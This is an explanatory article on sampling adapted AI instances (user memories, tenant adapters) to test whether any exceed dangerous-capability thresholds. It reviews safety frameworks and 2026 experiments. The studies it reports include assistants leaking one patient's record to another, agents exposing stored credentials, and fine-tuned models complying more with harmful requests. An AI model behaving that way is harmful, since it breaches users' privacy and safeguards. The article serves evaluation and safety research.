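# Statistical sampling of personalized and tenant-specific AI instances for capability testing

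## What an adapted instance is and what a sample of them can show

Capability testing measures what an AI model can do. In safety work, the main concern is whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Developers mostly run these tests before they release a model. After release, a consumer service writes a memory for each user, and a company may have a small set of extra weights trained on its own documents. Within months, the one tested model has become many systems with different memories or extra weights.

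The *base model* is the released model that all these systems share. An *adapted instance* is the base model together with the accumulated state of one user or one *tenant*, an organisation whose staff use the model in a separate environment with its own data and settings. A provider can serve everybody with the same weights and load each user's state when a conversation begins. In that case, an adapted instance is mostly stored data, which an assessor could in principle attach to a test copy of the model. Because no assessor could do this for every user of a large service, sampling is needed. Statistical sampling means testing some of the instances, chosen by a known rule, and using the results to infer how many of the others could have the capability being tested.

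### How one model turns into many systems

The most familiar way to adapt an instance is to give it a memory of its user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which the system wrote only when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a travel date. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on the user's past chats. OpenAI built the 2026 version on that process and designed it for hundreds of millions of users and histories of several years. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check compatibility, whereas with memory it recommends one particular trigger based on the user's own camera, housing and strobes. OpenAI evaluates the feature's usefulness, measuring how well it carries context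 forward, follows preferences and stays current.

Background consolidation is also available to developers through Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for building agents (programs in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process, in research preview, that goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and rewrites the memory. The developer can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. An instance can therefore change overnight without anyone using it, so a test result describes the instance only as it was on the test date. Because the process gathers lessons across several agents, two instances may also hold the same lesson, in which case they are not fully independent evidence.

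Such a process stores skills, among other things, meaning procedures for doing particular kinds of task. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, runs agents on the same service, and they store workarounds for awkward file types and methods that suit particular tools. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's tests but does not describe the tests.

A retrieval store holds documents or notes outside the model. At each request, the system searches the store and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Mem0, a memory layer that developers attach to their own agents, is a current example. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights trained for one customer and loaded on top of the base model. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, offers this kind of fine-tuning to companies.

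*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts these mechanisms by where the state persists: in the text currently before the model, in its stored internal activations, in an external store, or in its parameters. The difference has practical weight. An assessor can read, date and remove single entries in an external store, whereas experience that training has spread across weights is hard to locate and hard to delete. The same paper proposes comparing an agent that has its accumulated state with the same agent after a reset. If *c*₀ is the base model's test score and *c*ᵢ the score of instance *i*, the comparison gives the effect of adaptation:

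Δᵢ = *c*ᵢ − *c*₀

Δᵢ may be zero or negative. Irrelevant or conflicting passages from a store can make answers worse, and as the store grows, a useful old entry can rank too low in search to be retrieved. *Adaptation volume*, a measure of how much an instance has taken in (such as the number of tokens written to memory or used in training), is therefore only a possible predictor of capability, and only experiments can show how good a predictor it is.

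Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue more generally for testing the deployed system. An answer may depend on retrieved documents, a memory store, a tool call and a decision about which model handles the request, so testing the model alone does not establish how the deployment behaves. Their argument is conceptual and concerns how to evaluate one deployment, and it does not address how to evaluate a million of them.

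### Threshold, share and bound

The *capability threshold*, written *T* here, is the test result at or above which an instance counts as having the capability of concern. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a capability threshold is instead a description in words. The "High" level for biology, for example, is meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a deployment may have reached the level described. *T* is close to an indicative threshold, because an assessor needs a score to decide which instances to count.

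An *exceeding instance* is one whose true capability is at or above *T*. If *K* of *N* instances are exceeding instances, the *exceeding share* is *P* = *K*/*N*. The *tolerated share* is the largest *P* the assessor will accept. Choosing it is a decision about risk and can't be reduced to a formula.

A sample gives an *upper bound* on *P*, not its exact value. The bound is the largest exceeding share still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Suppose an assessor tests some instances and finds none that exceeds. The best single estimate of *P* is then zero, but a fleet with a small positive *P* could easily have produced the same result. To find the upper bound, the assessor raises the hypothetical share until a sample of that size with no exceeding instances would occur only 5% of the time. The fleet passes if the bound is no higher than the tolerated share. A larger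 sample with no exceeding instances lowers the bound, and sample-size formulas give the exact amount.

All of this assumes that the base model scores below *T*. If the base model scores at or above *T*, nearly every instance does too unless adaptation has made it worse, so sampling reveals little about that capability. The method is most useful when the base model scores just below *T*, where a modest Δᵢ is enough to raise an instance's score above it.

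### The example fleet

The worked numbers all refer to one invented *example fleet*, which has 1,000,000 personal memory states in three groups.

| Group | Personal memory states | Share of adaptation volume | Volume per state (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900,000 | 20% | 1 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 40% | 20 |
| Heavy | 10,000 | 40% | 180 |

The fleet also has 2,000 tenants, each with one shared adapter and 200 *seats* (a seat is one employee's access), for a total of 400,000 seats. The tolerated share of exceeding instances is 0.1% at 95% confidence, which allows 1,000 among the personal memory states and two among the tenants.

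The tolerance applies to each population separately because a pooled tolerance could allow too many exceeding instances among tenants. The whole fleet has 1,002,000 adapted instances, and 0.1% of that is 1,002. If all 1,002 exceeding instances were tenant adapters, the pooled fleet would still pass, even though more than half of all tenants, with about 200,000 employees, would be running an exceeding instance.

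### Four questions that one number cannot answer

The question of how many instances exceed the threshold is about *P*. A simple random sample suits this question because every instance has the same chance of selection and so counts equally. This is also a weakness, because an instance that somebody opened once and abandoned counts as much as one in use all day.

Anyone worried about what flows out of the service will want to know instead what share of usage passes through exceeding instances. With *u*ᵢ for the usage of instance *i*, and *x*ᵢ equal to 1 if the instance exceeds and 0 if it does not, that share is

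*Q* = Σ*u*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*u*ᵢ

*P* and *Q* can differ widely. If the example fleet has exactly 1,000 exceeding personal memory states, *P* is 0.1%. Assuming for simplicity that usage is proportional to adaptation volume, 4% of usage passes through those states if all are typical heavy states, and about 0.02% if all are typical light states. Abbas and colleagues propose usage-based limits, which cap the probability of each critical failure *per request*, so a busy instance counts for more than an idle one.

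The capability of the most capable instance is the maximum of *c*ᵢ. The exceeding share *P* provides almost no information about this maximum, because *P* is the same whether a thousand instances barely clear the threshold or clear it by a wide margin. A random sample is also a poor way to find the most capable instance. If an assessor draws 3,000 of the million personal memory states, the chance of including the most capable one is 0.3%.

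A single confirmed case is enough to show that some instance exceeds, but showing by sampling that none does is nearly impossible. If one personal memory state in the million exceeds, a random sample of 500,000 misses it half the time, and an assessor would have to test 950,000 for a 95% chance of including it. A fleet that passes at 0.1% may still contain up to 1,000 exceeding personal instances, so nobody should report such a pass as "no instance exceeds".

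Which of these measures matters most depends on how the harm would occur. If one determined person with one capable instance could cause it, the relevant measure is the maximum. That person may have built up the instance's memory on purpose, in which case the instance would be far from typical. If the harm would come from many small failures or widespread casual misuse, the usage share is the better guide. The exceeding share shows only how far the developer's conclusion about the base model still holds for the systems people actually use.

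### What current safety frameworks require

As of the end of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a scheme for sampling adapted instances and testing them for dangerous capabilities. None of the main safety frameworks appears to require one either, though the evidence for this is stronger for some frameworks than for others.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the resulting risks. Its examples include a significant change in the conditions under which OpenAI offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or adding significant new features. A new memory system could well qualify, but OpenAI would have to test only the deployment and would have no duty to examine the memories that users later build up. Under a footnote, models that OpenAI itself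 fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". Such a rule would be somewhat circular for tenant adapters, because if none of them are tested, it is hard to see what other than an incident would provide that reason.

A fair reply is that OpenAI tries to measure the full capability that an adversary could extract. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. If these methods draw out more capability than an ordinary memory or adapter adds, and the base model still stays below the threshold, the result covers its adapted instances too. The argument depends on how much more they draw out, which OpenAI does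 not claim to know. Its framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A lower bound for the base model on the day of the test cannot serve as an upper bound for instances that have since taken in two more years of material.

In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It keeps the lower-bound wording and places tests before deployment, though risk assessment may continue afterwards through monitoring and incident investigations. Its provisions on risk analysis allow sampling of adapted instances but do not call for it.

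The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI too was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and no successor seems to have appeared by the end of October. On 29 October, OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it has a new section on using context, memory and personalisation proportionately and with respect for privacy. These rules govern conduct and do not involve measuring what a model can do with a given memory.

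Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Since version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, the policy has involved Risk Reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. The policy's version log, which runs to version 3.3 of 26 May, records no provision for instances with memory or customer adapters (Anthropic, 2026). However, the log is weaker evidence than the policy's own wording, and risk "across all deployed models" might be read to include instances that users have adapted.

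*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, lists Google DeepMind among the twelve companies with a published policy. The negative finding for Google DeepMind's framework and for the text of the EU code rests only on the absence of any known provision. A firm answer on either would require checking its wording. That wording is becoming more important because new legislation increasingly builds company frameworks into reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve of them against 65 criteria.

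## Experiments on how far memory and fine-tuning change a model

Adaptation can make an AI instance better at tasks it has seen before, make it comply with harmful requests that the base model refused, or give it a hazardous capability that the base model lacks. These changes are easy to confuse. An instance that refuses less is not necessarily closer to a capability threshold, because threshold tests such as OpenAI's already use a model that hardly ever refuses.

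Several experiments from 2026 hold the base model fixed and vary only the accumulated state, so the difference between their arms estimates Δᵢ on the test used. They measured gains on familiar tasks and drops in refusals, but none measured a hazardous capability.

### Memory and repeated tasks

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a public benchmark with simulated customers. The agent solves a task if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. It has to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules. The comparison agent could search the same documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

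Two other versions of the agent had a memory that started empty. After each conversation, one version learned only whether it had succeeded, while the other also received the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. Both then wrote a short rule into memory about what to do or avoid in similar situations. Each version attempted every task four times, for a total of 388 conversations per version.

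With Mistral Large, an open-weights model, the comparison agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. The version that learned only from verdicts reached 10.3%, and the version that received corrections reached 17.0%, or 2.6 times the baseline. Of the 84 tasks the comparison agent never solved, the corrected agent solved 22 at least once. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%, which is only 1.6 times the baseline but a larger gain in percentage points (15 against 11). For a capability threshold, the gain in points matters more than the ratio, because a weak model can multiply its score several times and still be far below *T*.

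The gains came almost entirely from repetition. All tasks had their first attempt before any had its second, so by the later first attempts the memory already held rules from most of the other tasks. These rules did not measurably help. On first attempts, the corrected Mistral agent solved 9 tasks and the comparison agent 6, a difference within the noise. By the fourth attempt, the corrected agent solved 23. Tablan and colleagues suggest that rules from other tasks did not help because each task in the benchmark tends to depend on its own decisive rule. Their experiment does not show whether memory helps with kinds of task that the agent has never met.

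Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory did more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise a situation before it can apply a rule. They also froze each model's memory and gave the other model read-only access to it. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's memory, and Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. Their argument is persuasive against plain copying of answers, but both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so the exchange shows that the memory transfers between models without showing that it helps with new problems.

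For an assessor, the frozen-memory results are the most useful part of the study. They show that testers can attach a stored memory to a model as read-only and measure its effect. They also show that a weaker model can gain more from another model's memory than from its own, since Mistral reached only 17.0% with the rules it had written itself. If users or tenants copy memories from one another, exceeding instances could therefore appear in groups.

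All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, though they have released their data and code. They ran each condition once, so their confidence intervals show how the result might change with other tasks, but not how it might change with a second memory built from scratch in the same way.

The companies' own figures come with much less detail. Harvey's roughly sixfold rise in completion rates came with "dreaming", Anthropic's name for its background consolidation of memory. Since no completion rate can exceed 100%, Harvey's must have started at about 17% or lower. A rise from 2% to 12% would fit the claim, as would one from 16% to 96%. Anthropic does not disclose the starting rate, the number of tasks or what counted as completion. It also does not say whether the comparison agents had ordinary memory or none, whether the tasks recurred, or how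 much the result varied between agents.

*ChatGPT can now remember better* (Arora, 2026) compares ChatGPT's 2026 memory system with those of 2024 and 2025 on three internal OpenAI evaluations. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, the score for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score on tasks where the passage of time matters from 52.2% to 75.1%. Arora does not specify which of the two older systems the lower figures describe. OpenAI gives no number of test conversations or users and no measure of the variation between users. Because the comparison is with older memory rather than an empty one, it gives no estimate of Δᵢ.

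The recall scores still matter for sampling because an instance can only benefit from stored material that it retrieves. When retrieval improves, the same amount of adaptation may have a larger effect. An assessor who had sampled ChatGPT instances under the older system could not assume that the results held under the new one, even for users who had added nothing to their memories.

### Separating memory from the work that fills it

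When researchers follow an instance over several months, its behavior may change because its memory has grown or because its user now makes different requests. The banking experiment avoided this problem. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it with an email assistant that worked through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dated from January 2000 to August 2001, shortly before the company collapsed. The assistant's safety violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the mail itself had become more sensitive.

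To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built up the model's memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, saving a snapshot each time. They put the same 40 test requests to every snapshot, in read-only mode so the tests didn't change the memory, and to the same model without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the system had retrieved. Because the requests stayed the same, any rise in violations from one snapshot to the next had to come from the memory.

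In a typical violation, an assistant at a medical practice answers one diabetic patient with details from another's record. This happens without any attack on the system, because the stored history makes the wrong record easy to retrieve. The study tested eight memory designs on Enron email and on two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the invented streams, designs that searched far back into the history reached memory-induced violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that kept mainly recent material stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the history weakened the upward trend for some designs but did not remove it, so a memory's content seems to matter more than the order in which it arrived.

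Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often violations occur in normal use. On randomly chosen requests, they found the same upward trend at lower rates.

They also tested agents that keep their memory as plain text files on a developer's computer. They filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work and checked whether the agents exposed passwords or similar credentials while carrying out 20 routine jobs. The violation rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in two of the 20 jobs (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on the other.

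This study measured unsafe use of stored content, which is closer to a loss of refusals than to a gain in ability, since the agents could have read out the credentials all along. The results give some support to the idea that adaptation volume predicts how an instance behaves, but none to the idea that it predicts what an instance can do. An assessor could use the same protocol to measure capability by replacing only the 40 requests with a capability test.

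### Fine-tuning and lost refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which evaluated 357 models. The researchers wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English, translated them into eight other languages, and trained adapters for six small base models. They trained each combination of base model, language and length of training with three random seeds, so that the three runs differed only by chance. They gave each model 440 harmful requests and recorded how often it complied.

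The table gives results for three of the base models, as the percentage of harmful English-language requests that the model complied with, averaged over the three seeds.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

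Gemma's compliance with harmful requests more than doubled in every column, while Qwen's fell. Qwen's fall may be a sign of damage from fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned Qwen models also answered fewer harmless requests. The larger models changed less when tested in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, one of them, Gemma-3-4B, complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language.

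For sampling, the most important feature of this design is that the training sets had the same number of examples and nearly the same content. Adaptation volume, counted in examples, therefore cannot explain why one Qwen adapter complied with 36.5% of the requests and another with 72.5%. Training settings also mattered. Portuguese raised Gemma's compliance more than English did at the original adapter strength, but less than English did when Hawkins and colleagues reduced that strength to a quarter.

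Refusals and general ability did not reliably change together. As compliance rose, Gemma-3-1B tended to score higher on a shortened test of general knowledge, while Llama-3.2-1B scored lower. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence that the two can change separately. Its adapter, which restores refusals after fine-tuning, lowered the rate of harmful responses by 11.5 percentage points on average and left accuracy on the customer's task almost unchanged.

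Before applying their repair, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on four ordinary language tasks, with 9,000 examples for each. The rate of harmful responses rose by 7.7 points on average, but the change varied widely between tasks. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose by about 6 points after training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and by about 25 after training to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Llama-3-8B's rate fell by about 3 points after training on yes/no questions about a text. The sentence-pair task caused the largest rise in Llama and the smallest in Qwen, so a tester would need to know both what a tenant trained on and how that base model reacts to pick out the worst adapters.

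*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such experiments because researchers often choose the amount of training arbitrarily, whereas a company keeps training until the model performs well on the company's own task. In the paper's experiments, harmful responses generally increased during the first one or two passes through the training data and decreased later, while accuracy on the task kept improving. A study that stops after one pass may therefore describe a model that no company would deploy. The main results of Hawkins and colleagues come from one pass, although three passes made little difference to most of their English-language results.

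Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four base models on five datasets, with four adapter settings and five passes each, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests. They selected the most accurate version for each of the four tasks with checkable answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on school mathematics raised accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5% and harmful responses from 5.1% to 6.9%. Training on harder science questions raised accuracy from 48.1% to 74.1%, but harmful responses fell to 3.6%. Accuracy on a customer's task can therefore improve while harmful responses become either more or less common.

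Their most extreme figure was misleading. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B appeared to give harmful responses to 48.7% of the requests, up from 27.0%. Many of these responses were single letters, because the model had learned to answer everything as if it were a multiple-choice question. The automated grader marked these letters as unsafe, although they showed a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

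The accuracy gains need the same caution. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 19.3% to 68.6% on those science questions, most of which offer four options. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably losing marks before adaptation by answering in the wrong format, and part of its gain probably came from learning the format rather than the science. Similarly, an instance might exceed *T* in a dangerous-capability test because adaptation taught it the answer format, even though the base model already had the knowledge. That would suggest that the base model's test was weak and needed better prompting.

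### From banking tasks to hazardous capabilities

Graders in the fine-tuning studies judged whether a model had complied with harmful requests, including questions about making bombs, or had said something harmful. They did not check whether its instructions would work, so the results do not measure dangerous capability. A small model that gives useless instructions fails such a test even though it has gained no ability. The studies also used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the frontier models that safety frameworks mainly cover.

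Memory could plausibly raise hazardous capability too. The banking agent improved because its memory supplied procedural knowledge it lacked. Laboratory work and computer intrusion also depend on such knowledge, such as why a step failed and what fixed it. A user who spends months on one difficult project and tells the system each time what worked gives it the kind of feedback that raised the banking scores.

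The argument has two weak points. First, the banking agent gained most when someone gave it the correct answer, and a novice trying to make a weapon has no such answers. With verdicts alone, the agent gained about 4 points, not 11. Second, the gains appeared on tasks the agent had already attempted. If memory helps only with repeated tasks, a standard test of dangerous capabilities would barely detect the gain, because it uses problems the instance has never seen. The instance could still be more dangerous when helping with the one project its user cares about.

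A direct experiment seems feasible. Researchers could take the frozen memories of people who work in a relevant field, attach them to a version of the model that does not refuse, and compare its scores with and without the memories. Refusals must be removed from both arms, because otherwise an instance that had only become more compliant would appear more capable.

### The spread between instances

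An average effect, even a reliable one, does not determine how many instances exceed the threshold. Suppose the base model scores 10 points below *T* and adaptation adds 5 points on average. If the effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected number of instances above *T* among the example fleet's million personal memory states is less than one. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it is about 6,200, far above the 1,000 that the tolerated share allows, and with 4 points it is about 106,000. Real effects may not follow a normal distribution, and a few very strong ones would make the average even less informative.

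No study here reports this spread for users or tenants. Tablan and colleagues built only one memory per condition. Al-Tawaha and colleagues show the variation between test requests, not between the histories of different users. They also found large differences between memory designs, but these help little because instances on one service will usually share a design. Hawkins and colleagues trained three models for each setting but published averages, which remove the variation between otherwise identical adapters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report standard deviations, but these come from adapter settings that the researchers chose. Harvey's result and OpenAI's scores are averages with no spread reported.

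The nearest substitute is a comparison of four adapters on the same base model, using results from Wang and colleagues. For Qwen3-1.7B, the change in harmful responses had a mean of about 13 points and a standard deviation of about 8. For Llama-3-8B, the mean was about 3.5 points and the standard deviation about 5. The spread was thus of the same order as the average effect, or larger. However, these figures concern refusals, and four tasks chosen by researchers are not a random sample of what customers do, so the figures are no basis for setting the spread in the example fleet.

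An assessor would therefore need a pilot study of real or realistic instances, and would have to allow for the noise in the test. If the assessor runs the test *m* times on each instance and averages the scores, the variance of those averages across instances is

*V* = σ²_Δ + σ²_test / *m*

where σ_Δ is the true standard deviation between instances and σ_test is the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same instance. The second term can be large. In a single run of 97 tasks with a success rate of 17%, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. Suppose a pilot tests each instance once and finds a standard deviation of 5 points, of which repeated tests attribute 4 to noise. The true spread is then √(25 − 16) = 3 points. With the base model 10 points below *T* and an average gain of 5, a spread of 5 points would put 16% of instances above the threshold, while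 a spread of 3 puts fewer than 5% there. A pilot that tested each instance only once could not tell these two fleets apart.

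## Usage records and the uneven spread of adaptation

A pilot study of real instances would take time, but the companies that run AI models already keep usage records. These records would be a quick guide to capability if the busiest instances were also the most adapted, and the most adapted were also the most capable.

### How concentrated usage is

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile of usage send six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. A firm at the 95th percentile sends only about twice as many messages per seat as the median firm, but seven times as many to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that staff set up with their own instructions and documents.

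Message counts reflect only part of the difference in use between firms. According to OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, a later release in its B2B Signals series, firms at the 95th percentile generate 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. OpenAI attributes 36% of the gap to the number of messages and the rest to deeper use, such as more complex requests with more context. Firms at the 95th percentile also send 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as typical firms do.

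These ratios don't show what share of all usage comes from the heaviest users. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that share for 2,635 users of Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record at Duke University's hospitals. The most intensive fifth of users accounted for 59.0% of 80,465 tasks. The study ranked users by tasks per active day, so the top fifth included some users (12.1% of the group) who had been active on only one day. Ranking by total tasks would give the top fifth at least as large a share. Some of the concentration probably arises because 1,768 of the users joined in the last 29 days of the 11-month record and had little time to build up usage.

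Adapter use is similarly uneven. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 24 days of records from Alibaba's commercial image-generation service in late 2024. The 44 most popular of its 874 adapters (5%) accounted for 53.5% of all uses. The most popular adapter was used 1,321 times and the median adapter five times. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every adapter gets equal use and close to 1 when a single adapter gets nearly all of it, was 0.749.

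The example fleet has a Gini coefficient of about 0.73 for adaptation volume if all states within a group have equal volume, and its top 5% hold about 58% of the total. These invented figures are close to the image service's real ones, though the real ones measure uses rather than stored material.

Other records are more extreme but harder to interpret. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of Alibaba's platform for running AI models, found that 29 of 2,412 clients made 90% of the requests in one workload over 48 hours. A client may be one person or an application with thousands of users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of requests from 314,970 users of another platform. Most users sent few requests, but a small group sent very many, and Nixon and colleagues suspect that some of that group are automated applications or proxy services. A busy account may therefore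 be one instance, thousands of instances, or a program that keeps no memory.

### Heavy tails and how to test for them

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Under an exponential distribution, each additional 1,000 messages cuts the share of users above that level by the same factor, so extreme users quickly become vanishingly rare. Under a *power law*, the share falls by the same factor only with each doubling:

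P(*X* > *x*) = (*x* / *x*_min)^−(α − 1)

Here *x*_min is the smallest value that the power law covers, and a lower exponent α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, half as many users send more than 2,000 messages as send more than 1,000, and a quarter as many send more than 4,000. The main alternative is the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of usage follows a bell curve. It is also heavy-tailed, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

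On a graph with logarithmic axes, the density of a power law is a straight line with slope −α. A log-normal gives a curve whose slope at *x* is

−1 − (ln *x* − μ) / σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln *x*. When σ is large, the slope changes slowly. With σ = 2, it steepens by only about 0.6 for every tenfold increase in *x*, so a limited stretch of the curve looks almost straight. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) uses a log-normal with this σ as a hard test case, because its counts resemble a power law over a wide range of sample sizes.

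The table shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Both distributions match the sixfold ratio OpenAI reports between workers at the 95th percentile and the median, and usage at other percentiles is given as a multiple of the median.

| Percentile of workers | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 95th | 6 | 6 |
| 99th | 13 | 21 |
| 99.9th | 29 | 126 |
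| 99.99th | 57 | 756 |

A modest survey could hardly distinguish the log-normal from the power law up to the 95th percentile, but they differ by a factor of 13 at the 99.99th. The top 5% of workers would send 29% of all messages under the log-normal and 51% under the power law. Any extrapolation to the most heavily adapted instances will therefore depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the standard test for a power law in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). The analyst fits a power law and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The analyst then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, fits a power law to each and measures the same gap. The p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets with a gap at least as large as that of the real data. *Power laws in citation distributions*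 (2014) used 1,000 artificial data sets.

A low p-value counts against the power law, but a high one does not establish it. A small sample can rarely rule a power law out, and another distribution may fit just as well. The second step therefore compares the log-likelihoods of the two fitted models:

*R* = *L*(power law) − *L*(alternative)

A positive *R* favours the power law, and a negative *R* favours the alternative. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) cautions against relying on the sign alone, because *R* varies by chance from sample to sample. If *R* is close to zero relative to that variation, the data cannot distinguish the two models.

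When Zhang and colleagues applied the first step to all 874 image adapters, they obtained a p-value of 0.003 and rejected a power law. For the 154 most used adapters, the p-value was 0.40, too high to reject one, and α was 2.04. They concluded only that the distribution is heavy-tailed. The result supports no stronger claim, because a log-normal might fit those 154 adapters equally well. If the power law did hold, an α this close to 2 would be a concern, because a power law with α at or below 2 has no finite average.

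The best public evidence on individual ChatGPT users is *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which analysed the donated chat histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had sent 427 prompts, and the quartiles were 150 and 1,203. Each quartile differs from the median by a factor of about 2.8, as it would in a log-normal distribution. However, a log-normal with those quartiles would have a mean of about 1,400 prompts, while the actual mean was 1,028. The tail in this group may therefore be lighter than log-normal, although paid volunteers may include few of the heaviest users.

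### From usage to adaptation

Usage is a useful proxy for adaptation because an unused instance has usually not adapted, and a provider can count requests without reading anyone's stored memory. Usage tracks adaptation less closely among heavily used instances.

Neither the hospital system nor the image service adapted through use. Scout kept no memory between tasks, so a clinician who had used it hundreds of times had the same system as a newcomer. An image adapter's weights are set in training and don't change when it generates pictures, so the adapter with 1,321 uses was the same as when its training ended. Concentration figures like these help to estimate *Q*, the share of usage that passes through exceeding instances, but they don't show which instances have adapted the most.

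Even regular users of a system with memory may have little stored in it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Fifteen had no saved memory entries. In Zaman and Hoque's larger group, 291 of the 1,057 users had none, possibly because some had switched memory off. An instance with no saved entries may still be adapted, since ChatGPT can also draw on past chats.

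Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of memory entries, and Zaman and Hoque found about 5%. The system selects the rest, so two people who send the same number of messages can end up with very different memories.

There appears to be no public data on how memory size is distributed across users. Dash and colleagues report 2,050 entries from 65 people, an average of 32 each, while Zaman and Hoque report 7,051 from 766 people, or about 9 each. The two averages may not be comparable, because Zaman and Hoque grouped entries by conversation. Neither paper reports the spread between users or the length of entries in tokens. A provider could supply both by recording the size of each memory, without reading its contents.

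Consolidation weakens the link further. In one of OpenAI's examples, the 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The new entry replaces the old one, so a memory can change for years without growing much. Merging entries or dropping stale ones could even shrink a frequent user's memory.

A cap on memory size would have a stronger effect. Suppose the provider of the example fleet limited every personal memory state to 20 units, the volume of a typical medium state. The 10,000 heavy states would shrink from 180 units each to 20, and their share of all adaptation volume would fall from 40% to about 7%. Usage could remain as concentrated as before, but testers could no longer use the logs to find the largest memories, because heavy and medium states would all be at the cap.

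Message counts can also understate how much an instance has been adapted. An employee can load a large archive into a custom GPT and then rarely use that GPT. According to OpenAI, the bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 GPTs. Some of these may hold a lot of material relative to the number of messages they receive.

### From adaptation to capability

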